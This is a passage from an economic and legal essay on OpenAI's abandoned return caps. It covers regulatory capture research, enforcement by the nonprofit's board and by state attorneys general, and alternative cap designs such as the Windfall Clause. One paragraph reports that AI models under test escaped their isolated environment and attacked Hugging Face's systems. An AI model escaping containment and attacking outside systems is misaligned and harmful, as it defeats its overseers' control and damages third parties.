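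However, assuming a single payout of $500 billion leaves out the chance of much larger ones, in which the residual was most valuable. The earlier option calculation included that chance, and at 60 percent volatility even its lower value for a growing cap, $236 billion, was far more than $130 billion. At 30 percent volatility, the residual is worth $202 billion if only the 2023 claim kept growing, but $54 billion if every claim did. The Foundation therefore got a poor price unless the escalator covered every claim and OpenAI's future was fairly predictable, or unless the caps would have badly damaged OpenAI's ability to raise money. The option values are somewhat too high because they assume no new capped claims.

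The calculations also leave out control. Obsolete reports Zvi Mowshowitz's view that control was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company, not counting the residual. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so it gave up only part of that control, but nobody has published a price for that part.

There is also a case for giving the nonprofit money sooner. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, the nonprofit might have become rich only after OpenAI had built AGI and paid off its investors. The Foundation plans to start with $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. If the dangerous period comes before the profits do, $25 billion spent in time could do more good than a much larger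 residual later. OpenAI could have given the nonprofit some of that money early without removing the caps, for instance by selling part of the nonprofit's residual to investors.

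## Who enforces a cap, and regulatory capture

A return cap lasts only if someone other than the company and its investors is able and willing to refuse to drop it. A regulator has that job for a utility's prices, and the nonprofit's board had it for OpenAI's cap, with two state attorneys general as a backstop. Any such enforcer may be subject to *capture*, meaning it comes to serve the party it should restrain.

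### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process by which regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This is stricter than common usage, which often applies the word to any decision that pleases an industry. Under their definition, anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

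Suppose a regulator lets a utility earn a 10 percent return when 8 percent would have been enough. The regulator may have miscalculated, had only the utility's own cost figures to go on, or studied good evidence and sincerely agreed with the utility that investors needed 10 percent. Shareholders gain the same amount in each case, but none of these is regulatory capture unless the utility deliberately hid better figures.

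*Power Play* describes a much clearer case from Ohio. Prosecutors charged the electric company FirstEnergy with bribing state politicians to put an industry-friendly lobbyist in charge of the utility commission and to pass a law that bailed out its nuclear plants.

Capture and a lack of information need different remedies, because better accounts can inform a regulator but do nothing about a bribe. Bad rules can also come from ideology, ignorance or a regulator's narrow mission, explanations that ProMarket credits to the economist Andrei Shleifer. Capture could explain why American utilities' allowed returns fell much more slowly than interest rates, but so could habit and infrequent hearings.

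Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Capture is weak if lobbying reduces a rule's value to the public, say from $100 billion to $60 billion, but the public is still better off with the rule. Capture is strong if the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it completely. By this standard, a return cap that investors have loosened is usually still better than none. The exception is a cap that does little except reassure people, who may donate money or leave the company unregulated as a result.

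### Stigler's argument and the evidence for it

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler made the best-known case for expecting capture. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Only the state can lawfully force people to pay or obey, and industries want to use that power. They may seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or help in fixing prices.

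Stigler's example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. He reckoned the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share cash with every newcomer, so they preferred the import limits. The $5 billion came to roughly $25 for each American, too little to make most people study oil policy, while a few companies had billions at stake.

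The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI, whose nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity. By the estimates in the previous section, the exchange of capped claims for shares left the nonprofit $47 billion to $89 billion worse off on a $500 billion payout. That loss is about $6 to $11 for each person alive, whereas Microsoft gained $25 billion to $31 billion by the same estimates.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. He looked at state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. States where the average rail journey was shorter had stricter limits, which is what we would expect if the railroads had influenced them. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail journeys may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. A government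 that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. Stigler himself called the results of his other test, on occupational licensing, "not robust".

Later events also fit the theory badly. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed many of the barriers that had protected airlines and trucking companies from competition. It also adopted environmental and consumer rules that businesses had fought.

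By 2006, economists had modeled many other kinds of influence, including future jobs, selective information and threats, according to Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture*, which emphasizes utilities. There was much less evidence about how often these work, and Moss and Carpenter cite the review on this point. They conclude that the more extreme diagnoses of capture "no longer have compelling evidence behind them". The contributors to their book examined agencies ranging from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation and found that capture was far from complete in each. Industries clearly influence regulators, and sometimes buy them, but the research doesn't support Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

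### Regulators who fear criticism

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) tests whether a dislike of public criticism might lead regulators to favor companies, even without any corruption.

In her model, a state commission must decide whether to review a utility's prices. If the utility's costs have fallen, a review will lower customers' bills, but the commission can't be sure whether costs have fallen. If it opens a review and is wrong, the utility will publicize the mistake, whereas if it wrongly does nothing, the utility makes extra money and keeps quiet. Commissioners who doubt their own judgment therefore do nothing too often.

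Reputation matters more to commissioners with short terms, because they will sooner depend on what future employers and colleagues think of them. The model therefore predicts that longer terms lead to more reviews when costs are falling. The usual theory of capture predicts the opposite, because a long term gives a utility and a commissioner time to build a corrupt relationship.

Leaver compared the two predictions using 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of the states changed their commissioners' terms during that period, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. The table shows the share of utilities that faced a new review:

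| | 1982 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Five states that changed the length of terms | 64 percent | 5 percent |
| States that kept terms of six years or more | 57 percent | 25 percent |

Reviews became rarer everywhere, but the drop was 26 percentage points larger where terms had changed. That estimate is imprecise because there are so few states (the standard error is about 15 points). In an analysis that controls for other differences, having a six-year term instead of a five-year one raised the chance of a review by about 6 points in an average year. The effect was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most.

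Longer terms also went with lower household electricity prices, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year. Leaver's 2007 working paper converts this into savings of about $20 a year per household, assuming that a home uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That is roughly three times the typical American amount, so about $7 is more realistic.

The records don't consistently show whether the commission or the utility asked for a review, which weakens the test somewhat. The test also rules out only one kind of capture, in which regulators sell favors and long terms make selling easier. In Leaver's model the utility threatens bad publicity to get easier treatment, and Carpenter and Moss's definition would probably count that as capture too. Her results mainly cast doubt on short terms as a remedy.

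Another remedy is to fund an advocate to challenge decisions that are too generous to the regulated company. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) report that 33 American states have created publicly funded consumer advocates, who can intervene in rate reviews and appeal the results in court.

Directors who enforce a return cap face the same lopsided criticism as utility commissioners. They will be blamed if they insist on the cap and a funding round collapses, but they may never be criticized for giving it up for too little in return.

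Anthropic has no return cap, but a trust has the power to elect a majority of its directors. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, the trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. If Leaver is right, such short terms make trustees more cautious about upsetting people.

### When the regulator knows too little

British water regulation is a recent failure with a different explanation. The government privatized the water companies in England and Wales in 1989. Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, later led a review of them, and his foreword to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025) calls for fundamental reform to restore trust in the industry.

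Ofwat, the economic regulator, sets water companies' price caps every five years, mainly by comparing their costs statistically. These comparisons can show what an average company should spend, but they are little help in judging whether a particular company is neglecting its pipes. Other regulators handle pollution and drinking water, so no regulator sees the whole company.

Cunliffe recommends both supervisors who know each company individually and more scrutiny of the pollution figures companies report about themselves. He would also merge England's regulators into one and let it block changes in a company's ownership. The British government has indicated it will abolish Ofwat, according to Freshfields' *Turning the tide*.

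The commission's Summary Report also recounts complaints that the targets in ministers' instructions to Ofwat were hard to measure, and that ministers offered little guidance on what to do when priorities conflicted. A regulator with vague instructions and poor information can fail the public even if no company has captured it.

Some proposed remedies would look like capture to an outsider. The economist Dieter Helm argues that investors demand higher returns because they fear future governments will break promises about water bills. Helm's *Water after the Cunliffe Commission* concludes that the review had to make investment less risky and raise returns. A regulator that accepted this argument and allowed higher profits would give the companies what they wanted, but could still be acting honestly.

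An enforcer with good information and a clear duty can stand up to companies, as Britain's telephone and electricity regulators did when they tightened price caps. OpenAI's board was in a much weaker position.

### The board that guarded OpenAI's cap

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit was a good choice to enforce the cap, because it owned the returns above the cap and its board had full control of the company. A utility regulator has no such direct stake in its decisions.

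But the board depended on other people for staff, money and computing power. In November 2023 it fired Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and within days Altman was chief executive again. Two of the directors who had voted to fire him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned, as they told the jury in Musk's lawsuit. *Amoral Drift* notes that the new directors came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry. Microsoft's executives reportedly gave their views on candidates for the new board, and the company then held a non-voting observer seat until mid-2024.

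Whether this was capture depends on facts still in dispute. Microsoft and the employees acted deliberately and got what they wanted. But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires a move away from the public interest, which depends on whether the board was right to fire Altman. One former director said the board fired him to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

Most of the directors who gave up the return cap held their seats because their predecessors had lost a dispute with Microsoft and the staff two years earlier. That dispute wasn't about the cap, but Microsoft and the staff were the two groups with the largest capped claims.

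Since the recapitalization, the nonprofit and the company have had separate boards with nearly the same members. If the nonprofit ever needs to demand money from the company, almost all the directors who should make the demand will also be responsible for the company that has to pay.

The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits only on the nonprofit's board and chairs its safety committee. OpenAI promised to appoint another nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the 2025 open letter, reported that OpenAI hadn't yet done so. The two directors who joined that July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

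The campaign also found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

### What the attorneys general protected

A charity's beneficiaries usually can't defend it themselves, so the law gives that job to the state. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there.

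Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to abandon its first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

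Officials may also have won the nonprofit a larger stake. The 80,000 Hours podcast's *The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025) puts the nonprofit's stake under the first plan at roughly 10 to 20 percent, compared with the 26 percent it received. At the $500 billion valuation, the difference is worth $30 billion to $80 billion. The increase may have had other causes too, but officials seem to have resisted a powerful company with some success.

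Both attorneys general let the deal go ahead in October 2025 in return for a set of commitments. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

| Commitment | What it protects |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Control |
| The nonprofit must approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission | Control |
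| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Safety |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model | Safety |
| The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | The nonprofit's work |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or gives up its special voting rights | Control |

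The nonprofit's money gets much less protection. Bonta's agreement not to object rested partly on the recapitalization being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. That judgment covered one exchange on one date and relied on information from OpenAI. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement gives a value for the residual the nonprofit surrendered. The memorandum contains no return cap and no minimum for the nonprofit's stake, and the nonprofit can sell its ordinary shares without giving the notice described in the table.

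The stake can therefore shrink. If OpenAI raised money three more times and sold new investors 10 percent of the company each time, the nonprofit's 26 percent would fall to 19 percent. On a $5 trillion payout, it would receive about $950 billion instead of $1.3 trillion, although the new money might make such a payout more likely. The stake has probably shrunk somewhat already. Not For Private Gain valued it at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which is about 23 percent of the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI that spring.

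The rule that directors may consider only the mission doesn't help here either, because it applies only to decisions about safety and security. Directors can also weigh investors' interests when they decide how many shares to issue or when to pay a dividend.

California also had a reason not to push OpenAI so hard that it might leave, though this isn't evidence of capture. The memorandum opens with praise for the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in the state, and its first commitment keeps the company's headquarters there.

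If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the attorney general can go to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement is therefore harder to undo than the cap was, at least for the things it covers.

### The lawsuit that ran out of time

Few people can enforce a nonprofit's promises. *Amoral Drift* explains that typically only the directors and the attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. Musk got as far as a trial because he had donated to OpenAI and claimed that it had broken the terms of a charitable trust.

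Elon Musk demanded as much as $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), and said any damages should go to OpenAI's charitable arm. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

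The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI's founders had wrongly enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. If he wins, the court could send the case back for a decision on the merits.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone defending a return cap, because a cap can erode over many years through higher multiples, an escalator, new claims and finally an exchange of shares. If an objector waits until the damage is obvious, the time limit may have started running at one of the earlier steps.

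Shareholders might also be able to sue now. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the restructuring, told 80,000 Hours that holders of at least 2 percent of the company could sue if directors ignored the safety mission in its charter. But shareholders would have little reason to sue for a larger payment to the nonprofit, since it would come out of their own profits. *Amoral Drift* describes the same problem with Anthropic's trust, where stockholders can sue the trustees but are unlikely to do so for permitting an unsafe but profitable strategy.

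### Can any guardian hold out?

Some legal scholars doubt that structures like OpenAI's can work at all. Weiss argues that formal powers, such as board seats and vetoes, matter less than who supplies the money, computing power and knowledge that a startup needs. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Outside directors also tend to know less about the technology than the founders do, so they may miss a danger even when nobody is pressing them to ignore it.

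*Amoral Drift* is named after the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for public companies' tendency to drop social commitments under market pressure. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people, limiting the power of ordinary shareholders but giving large stakes in future profits to employees and technology suppliers, whom they can't easily replace. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" and advises AI companies to worry about everyone they pay in equity.

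The events of November 2023 fit both arguments well, though they were a single crisis over one man's job. They are weaker evidence against return caps. OpenAI did cap employees' and suppliers' gains, as the chapter's argument calls for, but the company was then worth far less than the total of its caps, so the caps hardly reduced what staff stood to lose if it collapsed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the nonprofit's safety committee. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. He had an interest in making the committee sound effective, but he was under oath. The testimony shows that part-time directors can slow a company under heavy commercial pressure, at least when their authority is explicit.

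OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models those delays affected or how long they lasted, so their cost is unknown. Delaying a release by a few weeks would cost investors far less than enforcing a cap on hundreds of billions of dollars, so directors who can delay a release might still be unable to enforce the cap over investors' objections.

The committee's record also looks less impressive since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier and decided they didn't need to stop it. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about these warning signs. The committee's four members are part-time, and OpenAI says they are overseeing the investigation.

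Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring but rated OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with 13 of the 20 commitments it checked. It rated three others potentially noncompliant, including the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. It had little evidence on many of the rest because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its powers or the agreement on staff and services.

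Some research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, is also encouraging. *Amoral Drift* reports that they do relatively well financially, and that they are better at keeping profit from taking over when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. At OpenAI, Altman is chief executive and sits on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

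## Cap designs that resist erosion

Better guardians would help, but a cap also lasts longer if its terms give the guardian less to defend. Caps have lost their effect in five ways so far: the cap escalates, its base grows, holders earn income that it doesn't count, the parties renegotiate it, or nobody enforces it. Some limits on investors' returns have survived for decades, but lawmakers and regulators have had to repair most of them.

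### Three dividend limits with a record

From 1847, British law generally limited gas companies' dividends to 10 percent a year on their share capital. Investors accepted about 5 percent from a safe company, so a £100 share paying £10 a year sold for around £200. When a company needed money, it often offered new £100 shares to existing shareholders at face value, which gave those shareholders a profit of about £100 a share without breaking the limit. A company that was already paying 10 percent also had little reason to cut costs.

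In the 1870s Parliament began to change both rules, starting in London. Gas companies had to auction new shares, so the premium went into the business. A sliding scale also tied dividends to prices. A company could raise its dividend by a quarter of a percentage point for each penny it cut from the price of a thousand cubic feet of gas, and had to lower it by the same amount for each penny it added. A company that cut its price by a shilling (12 pence) could pay 13 percent instead of 10. Customers and shareholders gained while the cost of making gas was falling. When coal prices and wages soared during the First World War, the scale cut dividends steeply, and in 1920 Parliament let companies reset their prices.

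A community interest company (CIC) is a British business that must serve a community purpose. An *asset lock* stops it from handing its property to its owners, and it can't convert into an ordinary company. When CICs were introduced in 2005, they had two dividend limits. The dividend on each share, as a percentage of what the shareholder had paid for it, could be at most 5 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. Total dividends could be at most 35 percent of the profits available for distribution. The regulator raised the per-share limit to 20 percent in 2010 and dropped it in 2014, on the grounds that it was complicated and put investors off.

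The owners of profitable CICs that had raised little capital gained most. A CIC with £10,000 of share capital and £100,000 of profit could pay £550 in dividends in early 2010, when the base rate was 0.5 percent, £2,000 under the 20 percent limit, and £35,000 now. With £1 million of share capital and the same profit, it could have paid £35,000 throughout, because the limit on total dividends was already the tighter one. The surviving limit is a share of profit, so investors gain when the company does well. It is easier to defend than a fixed ceiling but restrains payouts less.

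The US Federal Reserve has the longest-running return cap of the three. Commercial banks own the shares of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, and from 1913 the law set their dividend at a fixed 6 percent a year and sent most of the remaining profit to the Treasury. In 2015 the commercial banks received about $1.7 billion in dividends, and the Treasury received roughly $98 billion of that year's earnings.

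Congress then needed money for highways, and a law passed that December gave banks with more than $10 billion in assets the lower of 6 percent and the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, then a little over 2 percent. Total dividends fell to about $0.7 billion in 2016. The Treasury gained, smaller banks kept their 6 percent, and large banks sued and lost. Unlike OpenAI's cap, this one became tighter, because Congress could change it without the banks' consent and national banks can't sell the shares or give up membership. Congress also didn't need new money from the banks.

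### Index the cap to inflation and set a deadline

The simplest fix to OpenAI's escalator would raise the cap only with consumer prices and cancel any claim still unpaid after a set period, such as 20 years. At 2.5 percent inflation, an indexed claim would be about a fifth of its size under the escalator after ten years. An indexed 6x cap would still allow investors a return of about 23 percent a year if they were paid after ten years, or 12 percent after twenty.

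Because of the deadline, delay costs the holders money instead of making them more. But as the deadline approaches, holders will press the company to earn money quickly, which is the wrong pressure to put on an AI developer. Whoever controls distributions could also hold the cash until the claims expire.

Phasing out investors' claims gradually would reduce the rush before a deadline. A claim with $100 billion unpaid after 15 years could shrink by $20 billion a year until it reached zero in year 20. To protect investors from a board that delays payment, the contract could require the company to pay out a fixed share of any spare cash. Neither change would stop the company from creating new claims or paying investors in other ways.

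### One ceiling for everyone, counting all income

Under OpenAI's old structure, each funding round added new claims ahead of the nonprofit. The alternative is a single ceiling that all holders share. In the opening example, the investor's $60 and the employees' $30 would become a common ceiling of $90, leaving the nonprofit $10 of a $100 payout. If the company then wanted to give a new investor a $20 claim, existing holders would have to give up $20 of their own claims. They would agree only if they expected the new investment to increase what they actually received. If they refused, the company could still pay the nonprofit to raise the ceiling.

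This works like the auction rule for gas shares, because existing holders can no longer issue new claims at the public's expense. However, a company may need far more capital than anyone foresaw, as OpenAI did. A ceiling set in 2019 would have been much too low by 2023, and the nonprofit would have faced constant requests to sell more room under it.

Counting all income is harder. Microsoft recorded $34.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fifteen months to September 2026, but most of that paid for computing. If the contract set a standard profit margin of 20 percent, $6.8 billion would count against Microsoft's ceiling, or about 7 percent of the original $92 billion. Once a supplier reached its ceiling, it would have little reason to keep selling, because further sales would earn it nothing. OpenAI could have avoided that problem by buying its computing power from companies that didn't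 own part of it, but in 2019 Microsoft was offering both the money and the computers. No contract could count everything, either, since an engineer who owns shares in a chipmaker gains from an AI boom regardless of the employer's ceiling.

### A graduated share

With a single threshold, the fight over where it lies is as fierce as possible once profits arrive. A graduated share starts earlier and rises more gently. Under one possible schedule, the nonprofit would get 20 percent of the first $300 billion distributed, 50 percent of the next $700 billion and 80 percent of anything beyond $1 trillion:

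| Total payout | Nonprofit's graduated share | Nonprofit's residual above a fixed $275 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | nothing |
| $300 billion | $60 billion | $25 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $410 billion | $725 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $3,610 billion | $4,725 billion |

The nonprofit would collect money from the first distribution, so a failure to pay would show up early. New investors would share the holders' part, and the nonprofit's part would stay the same. But a graduated share is better at spreading wealth than at restraining the holders from taking risks. In the earlier choice between a safe $300 billion and a risky $1,000 billion, holders under the $275 billion cap would accept no risk. Under this schedule, they would take the gamble if its chance of success were above 41 percent, compared with 30 percent for owners with no limit.

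*The Windfall Clause* sets out the best-developed plan of this kind, a promise that AI companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of extreme profits. It works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of annual profit. The boundaries of the slices are shares of world output, so they rise as the world economy grows.

The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

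| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 percent | $268 billion | nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent | nothing | nothing |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. The 1 percent rate brings in little money, but the paper includes it to show that signatories intend to pay and to test the system before large sums are at stake. The top rate stays at 50 percent so that a signatory always gains by earning more.

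The paper argues that signing costs a company little. If a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching these profits by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year forever, the paper puts the expected cost at about $649 million. That is 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor, Gilead Sciences, gave away in 2015. (The paper rounds its discount rate to 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, the cost is nearer $980 million.) The clause looks cheaper than this comparison suggests, because Gilead's donation covered a single year and the clause's cost covers all future years. But by the same method, a company that saw a 20 percent chance would face an expected cost of about $13 billion, so it is better to sign before anyone thinks success is likely.

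This also matters legally because directors must be able to justify a large donation to shareholders. The paper compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Courts judge such a decision by its value when the directors made it, and the paper predicts that they would treat a windfall promise the same way.

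The thresholds leave a gap that the short paper doesn't discuss. If two companies each earned half of the $5 trillion, each would stay just below 1 percent of world output, and together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. A signatory could try to split itself up to owe less, so the clause would have to treat companies under common ownership as one. Ordinary competition between separately owned companies would also reduce the total owed.

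The definition of profit matters as much as the rates. The clause would have cost OpenAI nothing in 2025, when it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Zitron also found a further $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, unrelated to selling AI. If the clause used net income, a charge like that could eliminate the year's payment from a company with an operating profit.

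### The Foundation's warrant

When OpenAI dropped its caps, it gave its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, a warrant as a different claim on extreme success. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The further the price is above that level on that date, the more shares the Foundation gets.

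OpenAI hasn't published the warrant's number of shares, formula or exact price. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) warns that without these terms, investors can't work out how much the warrant will dilute them. People also can't hold the Foundation to a fair comparison between the warrant and the old caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says its verdict on the whole exchange depends on the missing terms.

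A tax filing shows that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The 26 percent stake doesn't include those rights, so they are probably the warrant. If so, the option formula from earlier can be used to estimate the warrant's size. With 60 percent volatility, a 4 percent interest rate and a strike price ten times today's share price, the right to buy one share in 15 years is worth about half a share now, so $26.8 billion corresponds to rights over roughly 10 percent of the company. At 50 percent volatility, it would be about 14 percent.

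If the 10 percent estimate is right, the Foundation would end up with just under a third of OpenAI no matter how high the price went. Under the old caps, its share of a very large payout would have approached 100 percent.

It's also unclear how the warrant works at the threshold. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation. That is ten times the October 2025 valuation, and an ordinary warrant with a tenfold strike price would only just begin to have value at that point. Either the Foundation gets a block of shares as soon as the price passes the threshold, or the report describes a valuation well above $5 trillion.

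A tenfold rise in 15 years is 16.6 percent a year, not far below the 20 percent escalator. The $1.25 trillion valuation reported for OpenAI in November 2026 is a quarter of the $5 trillion target. If OpenAI grew by 10 percent a year from there, it would be worth about $4.75 trillion in October 2040, and the warrant would pay nothing. The valuation needed is actually above $5 trillion, because the test uses the share price, and every new share OpenAI has sold since 2025 raises the valuation needed to reach a given price. Dividends could also keep the share price down while shareholders earn large returns, unless the terms adjust for them.

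Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for speed when the public needs caution, and that this could influence the safety committee. Uncapped shares already create some of that pressure, but testing the share price on a single date adds to it. If the price were close to the warrant's threshold in 2039, delaying a major model by a year could cost the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars.

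### Outside consent and an independent price

None of these terms would have preserved OpenAI's cap, because the parties could still have replaced them. A contract can make replacement harder by requiring the consent of a body independent of the company. In Guasch's concession data, renegotiation was much rarer where a regulator existed, though other differences may explain part of that gap.

OpenAI's agreements with two states partly achieve this. Not For Private Gain reports that the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine a deal that narrows the nonprofit's rights, and that senior executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly. But the attorneys general get only 21 days' notice of such a deal, whereas the Delaware Department of Justice took more than a year to review the 2025 recapitalization.

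The nonprofit's approval rights protect its voting power better than its financial interest. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the nonprofit's approval for company actions such as selling material assets or creating new shares that can vote for directors, but not for authorizing more Class B common stock, the ordinary class. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

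Consent to removing a cap isn't enough if the price is wrong. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explains that removing a cap takes an asset from a charity, so the buyers must pay full market value. No market existed for OpenAI's residual, the charity's claim on returns above the cap, and the bankers had disagreed widely about the value of the whole company.

A cap could create a market for the nonprofit's residual in advance. If the nonprofit auctioned 2 percent of its residual and outside investors paid $5 billion, that price would value the whole residual at about $250 billion, and nobody could plausibly buy out the rest for half that. The outside investors would also lose money if the company removed the cap without paying enough for the residual, so they would have a reason to sue, and they could afford to. They would probably bid low at first because they would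 fear such a removal. Since they would want extreme profits at least as much as the nonprofit does, the auction would be a better way to protect wealth for the public than to encourage caution.

### Limits and taxes set by law

A law doesn't need the company's agreement, and it can cover every competitor, which removes most of the disadvantage a lab faces when it alone is capped. Most proposals in 2025 and 2026 have been for a share of AI companies' income or ownership, not a ceiling on returns.

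Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" in May 2025, under which perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models would go to the government. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to its report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November. At that rate, a 3 percent tax would raise about $1.5 billion a year from OpenAI. Revenue is harder to disguise than profit, but the tax would also fall on companies that are losing money, and the amount it raised would grow only in line with sales.

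Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on large companies' use of AI and robots in October 2025. The same month, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the ideas it thought worth studying. OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper.

Altman had described a more specific version in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, companies above a certain size would give a public fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value. The fund would own about 22 percent of a company after ten years, nearly as much as the Foundation got in 2025. Nobody would have to define profit or set a cap, and the company would keep its cash. The weakness is that a government that owns a fifth of every AI company stands to lose money whenever it slows one down.

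In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants that Congress had intended as subsidies. The deal shows that a government can obtain shares quickly when a company needs its money. A profitable AI company has less reason to give up shares, so a public stake in one would probably need legislation.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Escalation | Growing base | Uncounted income | Renegotiation | Weak enforcement |
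|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation index with a deadline | strong | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| One ceiling counting all income | depends on the index | strong | partial | weak | weak |
| Graduated share of payouts | strong | strong | weak | partial | partial |
| Outside consent and independent price | weak | partial | weak | strong | partial |
| Law or tax on every developer | strong | strong | partial | partial | strong |
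| The Foundation's shares and warrant | partial | weak | weak | partial | weak |

These ratings are judgments. A law scores only "partial" on renegotiation because a legislature can repeal it, and outside consent scores "weak" on escalation because a guardian can't object to a 20 percent increase that the contract already contains. One contract could combine an inflation index, a single ceiling and outside consent, but uncounted income would remain the largest gap because no design deals with it fully.

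### Profits ten times higher than forecast

Suppose investors expect a company to earn and distribute $50 billion a year from 2031 through 2040. OpenAI could reach that with five times its current revenue and a 20 percent margin. If profits were instead ten times higher, they would be $500 billion a year, or $5 trillion over the decade.

The calculation compares a single ceiling, the Windfall Clause and a warrant with OpenAI's old caps, applying the 20 percent escalator to every unpaid claim under the old caps. The single ceiling and the old caps both start from $275 billion in 2024 and add no new claims. The calculation assumes 2.5 percent inflation and no deadline for the single ceiling. For the Windfall Clause, it assumes that world output stays at $150 trillion. For the warrant, it assumes that the Foundation has rights over 10 percent of the company and that the company is worth 20 times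 its annual profit in 2040.

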